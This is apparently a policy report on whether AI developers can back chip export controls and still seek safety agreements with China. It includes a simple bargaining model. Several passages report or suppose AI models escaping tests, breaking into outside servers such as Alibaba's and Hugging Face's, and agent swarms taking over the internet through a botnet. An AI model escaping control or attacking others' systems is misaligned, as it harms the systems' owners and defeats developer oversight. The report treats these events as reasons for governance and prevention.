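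The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control, on the grounds that a badly controlled model anywhere endangers everyone. It thinks American companies might benefit from publishing some safety methods even if Chinese companies published nothing in return, since Chinese developers could build those methods into the models they release worldwide. The US set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. A developer could use a similar test and share a method for controlling a model if it can explain the method without explaining how to build the model.

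### Export law and competition law

US export law restricts what an American company can share in private, even with a Chinese researcher its staff meet in San Francisco. Researchers also have to check their partners against sanctions lists and their subject against the Commerce Control List, which includes some encryption software. Verification tools use techniques similar to encryption, so a company might need a licence for a device meant to help two governments trust each other. Publishing research openly usually avoids the problem, which is another reason to prefer open papers to closed workshops.

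Competition law is a greater obstacle to a joint slowdown. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, regulators could treat them like any other competitors that agreed to hold back a product. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". IFP wants US regulators to promise that companies may exchange information about distillation attacks, as they did for cybersecurity threats in 2014. That promise would protect warnings about an attacker but not an agreement to slow down. Companies would probably need the US government's explicit approval for such an agreement, and Chinese companies would also need Beijing's approval.

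The law leaves more room for contact points. Suppose that on a Saturday night an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into servers at Alibaba. Alibaba's engineers would see an attack from the United States and might reasonably suspect the US government. The developer could call to tell them what the model was, which machines it had reached and how to block it. To make that call possible, each company needs a named person on duty, and both need to have agreed on what a warning should contain.

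Reuters reported before the September talks that the US government had suggested something similar, with American and Chinese AI companies policing themselves and sharing information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. The Center for American Progress called self-policing insufficient after the summer's escapes. It is insufficient as a substitute for rules, but the government's suggestion would give a developer a good argument when asking Washington for permission to set up a contact point.

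### What companies have done so far

Developers' most visible step towards an agreement came from their staff, in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,300 signatures by August. Because the letter does not specify what pacing would involve, it was easier to sign but also harder to act on.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed pacing. Anthropic wanted an industry-wide mechanism as soon as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development as needed. Both companies had paused some training after their models attacked outsiders, but neither turned its support for pacing into a formal pause. Clymer's rule is that a company should take a coordinated pause whenever one is plausible. To follow it, the two companies would need to test how plausible a pause is, for example by paying for verification work on the scale that IFP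 describes, including a test cluster, which would cost much more than an endorsement.

Company staff have also met Chinese experts in Track II dialogues, in which people from two countries talk without officially representing their governments. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had attended two such meetings in Geneva in 2023, with participants from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. Scientists in another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have issued joint statements. At such meetings, people can test ideas that their governments are not ready to propose, and company engineers can say whether an inspection would be practical. Nothing agreed at these meetings is binding, and because they are usually private, outsiders can rarely tell whether they changed a company's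 plans.

Ties between universities are closer. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since. A developer that wants Chinese contacts could start with these researchers, who have working relationships that companies mostly lack.

Chinese developers' own safety pledges offer some common ground. IFP treats three Chinese developers' signing of the Seoul commitments as a precedent for shared guidelines. The precedent is weak, because none of the three published the safety framework it had promised, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which matter more to an AI race, signed only China's domestic pledges.

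The dispute over distillation has since worsened relations between American and Chinese developers. Their engineers might still be able to discuss incident warnings or inspection equipment at a meeting hosted by a university or a third country, so neither side would have to invite the other.

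## Can a developer back export controls and still seek an agreement with China?

A developer can back chip export controls and still support small agreements with China, such as an emergency contact line. Combining the controls with an agreement to slow AI development is harder. The controls make the US more likely to win an AI race, which gives China a reason to sign and the US a reason to refuse.

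Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the clearest example of someone trying to do both. In three essays published between June and November 2026, he asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China, and from September he also asked it to coordinate with China on safety.

### A coalition that China could join only by changing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons and thinks it may matter even more. He imagines a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses, where 10 million could work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He suggests that a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

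He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety rules, track terrorists who try to build weapons with AI, and defend each other against hostile AI. He thinks the US controls on China need to be "expanded, tightened, and coordinated", and he calls two of the chip bills in Congress a good first step.

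China could join in principle, because the coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit any country that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and accept safeguards against it, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of its control over the population in return for chips. It is very unlikely to agree. The June essay proposes no talks with governments that stay outside, and would have democracies "contain and outcompete" the repressive ones.

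Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Amodei said he did not support banning these models, because a ban would not address his most serious security concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and for action against distillation.

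### What changed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that by September he was convinced AI companies had to slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

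The essay is more open to cooperation than the June one, but it is no friendlier to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing both that global pacing "will require cooperation with China" and that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of foreign data centres.

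In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomed the new US–China channel for reporting AI incidents, but he still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In early December, EconoTimes reported him as saying that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted it would last (*Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

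### How China replied

China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay within two days. A spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that shutting China out would itself raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

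Amodei's requests looked like part of a campaign because they came a few days after the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a longer *Global Times* article republished by People's Daily Online, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who calls Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless". Xiang's more serious objection is that Amodei says pacing AI will need China's help, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to a commercial motive, since Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's on cost and performance.

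The most careful Chinese criticism came from Fudan University in June. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that Amodei's proposals would serve Anthropic in several ways. Mandatory testing would add little work for Anthropic, which already does much of it, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. A reputation for safety could also attract investors before the company sold shares to the public.

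Yao and Guo also think that Amodei was trying to repair Anthropic's relationship with the Trump administration. They note that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, though such weapons are dangerous everywhere. Repairing that relationship is a weaker explanation for his views on China, because Anthropic had already campaigned for chip controls in 2025 and publicly attacked Trump's decision to allow H200 sales.

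Yao and Guo's best point is that a company can become a target of state power if it ties its strategy to that power. Amodei had asked for stronger export controls, and on 12 June, the day after he published his essay, the government issued an order that used export law to cut off his own company's foreign customers.

### American and British critics

Some Western critics think Amodei is too hard on China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of stirring up an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks he asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, how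 China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should expect the US to control an AI powerful enough to provide one.

Others think he is too soft. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, Jensen Huang also came out against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared, while the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the day it was published.

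In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the proposal coming from Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that the industry should police itself. The objection also applies to Amodei's foreign policy, because a leading company benefits if everyone slows down at once and its foreign rivals get fewer chips. This is a reason for somebody else to set the terms, but it does not settle whether export controls and an agreement can work together.

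### Why the two might fit

A lead over China could give the US time to be more cautious in developing AI. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. With a lead of about eight months, the US could not take that much time alone without falling behind. It would need a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, so a developer can coherently support export controls to extend the lead while seeking an agreement to slow down.

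The difficulty is that export controls take time to work. Amodei predicts that his measures would widen the lead over three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the *Global Times* article as reprinted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His botnet warning concerns the next six to 12 months. New controls cannot add much to the lead by then, so an early slowdown would have to rely on the existing lead and whatever China agreed to.

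Scarcity could also give China a reason to negotiate. A country short of chips gains from an agreement that stops its rival from getting further ahead, and the US could offer it chips in return. Scarcity would also leave inspectors with fewer chips to count. IFP likewise recommends both tighter controls and preparing for an agreement. It has no AI models to sell, so commercial motives like Anthropic's cannot explain its position.

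### Why they might clash

Export controls give Chinese companies practice in hiding chips. An agreement like Plan A would rely partly on sales records to find existing chips, but a smuggled chip has a false record or none. A government that signed a treaty and wanted to cheat could use the smugglers' front companies and shipping routes. Better tracking would help against smuggling now and make chips easier to count later, so smuggling is a stronger argument against badly enforced controls than against controls in general.

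The controls also damage trust. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while the US restricts China's computing power. Amodei's wording may add to the problem. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The letter acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders, who would make this decision.

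Export controls and distrust did not prevent talks in the autumn of 2026. Beijing attacked Amodei's essay on 14 September, and 11 days later the White House announced the new dialogue with China. In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department's new rule on overseas data centres. But an incident channel requires little of either country. Letting American inspectors count chips that Washington has tried to keep out of China would be a far larger concession, and nobody has tested whether Beijing would make it.

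The remaining worry is that a bigger lead will tempt the US to race, while Anthropic expects a bigger lead to make caution easier. Both could be true, because a country that is further ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken but also has more to gain from pressing on.

### A small bargaining model

The simple arithmetic model below helps to show when the temptation is too strong to resist. The model is original to this report, not proposed by Amodei or his critics, and its numbers are invented.

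Two countries can race or sign a verified deal. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth −10. Racing also costs each country D, because rushed AI might escape control or cause a disaster. The deal is worth 0 to both. If the leader's chance of winning is p, racing is worth:

leader: 10p − 10(1 − p) − D = 20p − 10 − D

follower: 10 − 20p − D

| Leader's chance of winning | Danger cost (D) | Racing is worth to the leader | Racing is worth to the follower | Result |
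|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | −4 | −4 | Both prefer the deal |
| 80% | 4 | +2 | −10 | The leader refuses |
| 80% | 8 | −2 | −14 | Both prefer the deal |
| 95% | 8 | +1 | −17 | The leader refuses |

When the danger from racing is set at 4, both countries want the deal at even odds. If export controls raise the leader's chance of winning to 80%, the follower wants the deal even more, but the leader does better by racing. The leader refuses the deal once its chance passes 70%. If the danger is set at 8, the leader still wants the deal at 80% and refuses only once its chance passes 90%.

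The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous the leader thinks racing is, compared with what it expects to win. If winning is worth V, losing is worth −V, and the leader's chance of winning is p, it prefers the deal only when the danger, D, is greater than V(2p − 1). With an 80% chance of winning, D has to exceed 60% of V.

This creates a problem for Amodei's essays, which argue that both the prize and the danger are enormous. They emphasise the prize with the comparison of marines and swordsmen, and the danger with the botnet warning. A reader who accepts both claims might favour a deal. Trump accepted that the prize was enormous, but said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns about AI and concluded that the US should stay ahead. His estimate matters more than Amodei's because only the US government can sign a deal.

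Amodei's own estimate of the risks is also unclear. He writes that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, said more bluntly in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is more than 10%.

### Controls and fear affect Beijing differently

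In the table, the controls don't help, because the follower already wanted a deal at even odds. They could help if China expected to win. Suppose China thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and subtracts only 1 for the danger. Racing is then worth +1 to China, so it refuses the deal. If controls cut its chance to 40%, racing would be worth −3 and it would sign.

Evidence of danger could have the same effect. If it raised Beijing's estimate of the cost from 1 to 4, racing at 60% odds would be worth −2. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China needs to be properly scared. The model supports giving this priority, because controls make China more willing to sign and the US less willing, whereas convincing evidence of danger makes both more willing. Some Chinese officials already seem worried. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for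 faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

A developer is well placed to supply such evidence because it sees its models' failures first. An account of how agents escaped from a test would probably persuade Chinese engineers more than another warning about Chinese leadership in AI would. The account would also have to convince people who suspect Anthropic of exaggerating for profit, so they would need to be able to reproduce the result.

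### An unequal deal, and what the model leaves out

The deal in the table treats both countries equally, so the leader has little reason to accept it. But when the danger cost is 4, racing leaves the two countries with a combined loss of 8 whatever the odds, so an unequal deal could still suit both. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, a deal worth +3 to the leader and −3 to the follower is better for both than racing. In practice, China might accept limits that left the US with more chips.

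Such a deal would be fragile if the controls kept tightening. Once the leader's chance of winning reached 90%, racing would be worth +4 to it, more than the +3 from the deal. China would foresee this and want the agreement to freeze the controls. Amodei's November phrase, "holding the line", is compatible with a freeze, but his June request to expand and tighten the controls would be compatible only if the US finished tightening them before it signed.

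The model also holds the danger cost constant, although the main safety argument for a lead is that it lets the leader race more carefully. Suppose an 80% chance of winning makes the US cautious enough to cut the danger cost from 4 to 2. Racing is then worth +4 to the US and −8 to China. Both are better off than in the careless race, but the US is even less interested in a deal. If the US used its lead to race more carefully, the world would be safer, but partly because that caution would replace an agreement. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the lead would also make an agreement more likely.

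The model also leaves out cheating, because it assumes that verification works. If each side expects the other to cheat, the deal has negative value for both and racing looks better. The model treats the US as a single player, so it leaves out the race among American companies.

A losing country has options besides racing or signing an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to sabotage its rival, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan. A follower that values racing at −10 might think even a dangerous alternative is worth trying, so the leader has a reason to offer an agreement before the follower becomes desperate.

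Chips could be part of that offer. In his June essay, Amodei would let China buy them if it joined a coalition against repression, while in his November essay he would coordinate on safety but keep the chip controls. A middle option, close to Belfield's, would let China import some advanced chips if it allowed inspectors to verify how it used them. A developer that wants both controls and an agreement could say publicly which controls it would support relaxing, and in exchange for what, so that officials in Beijing could distinguish its position from a demand that China stay behind permanently.
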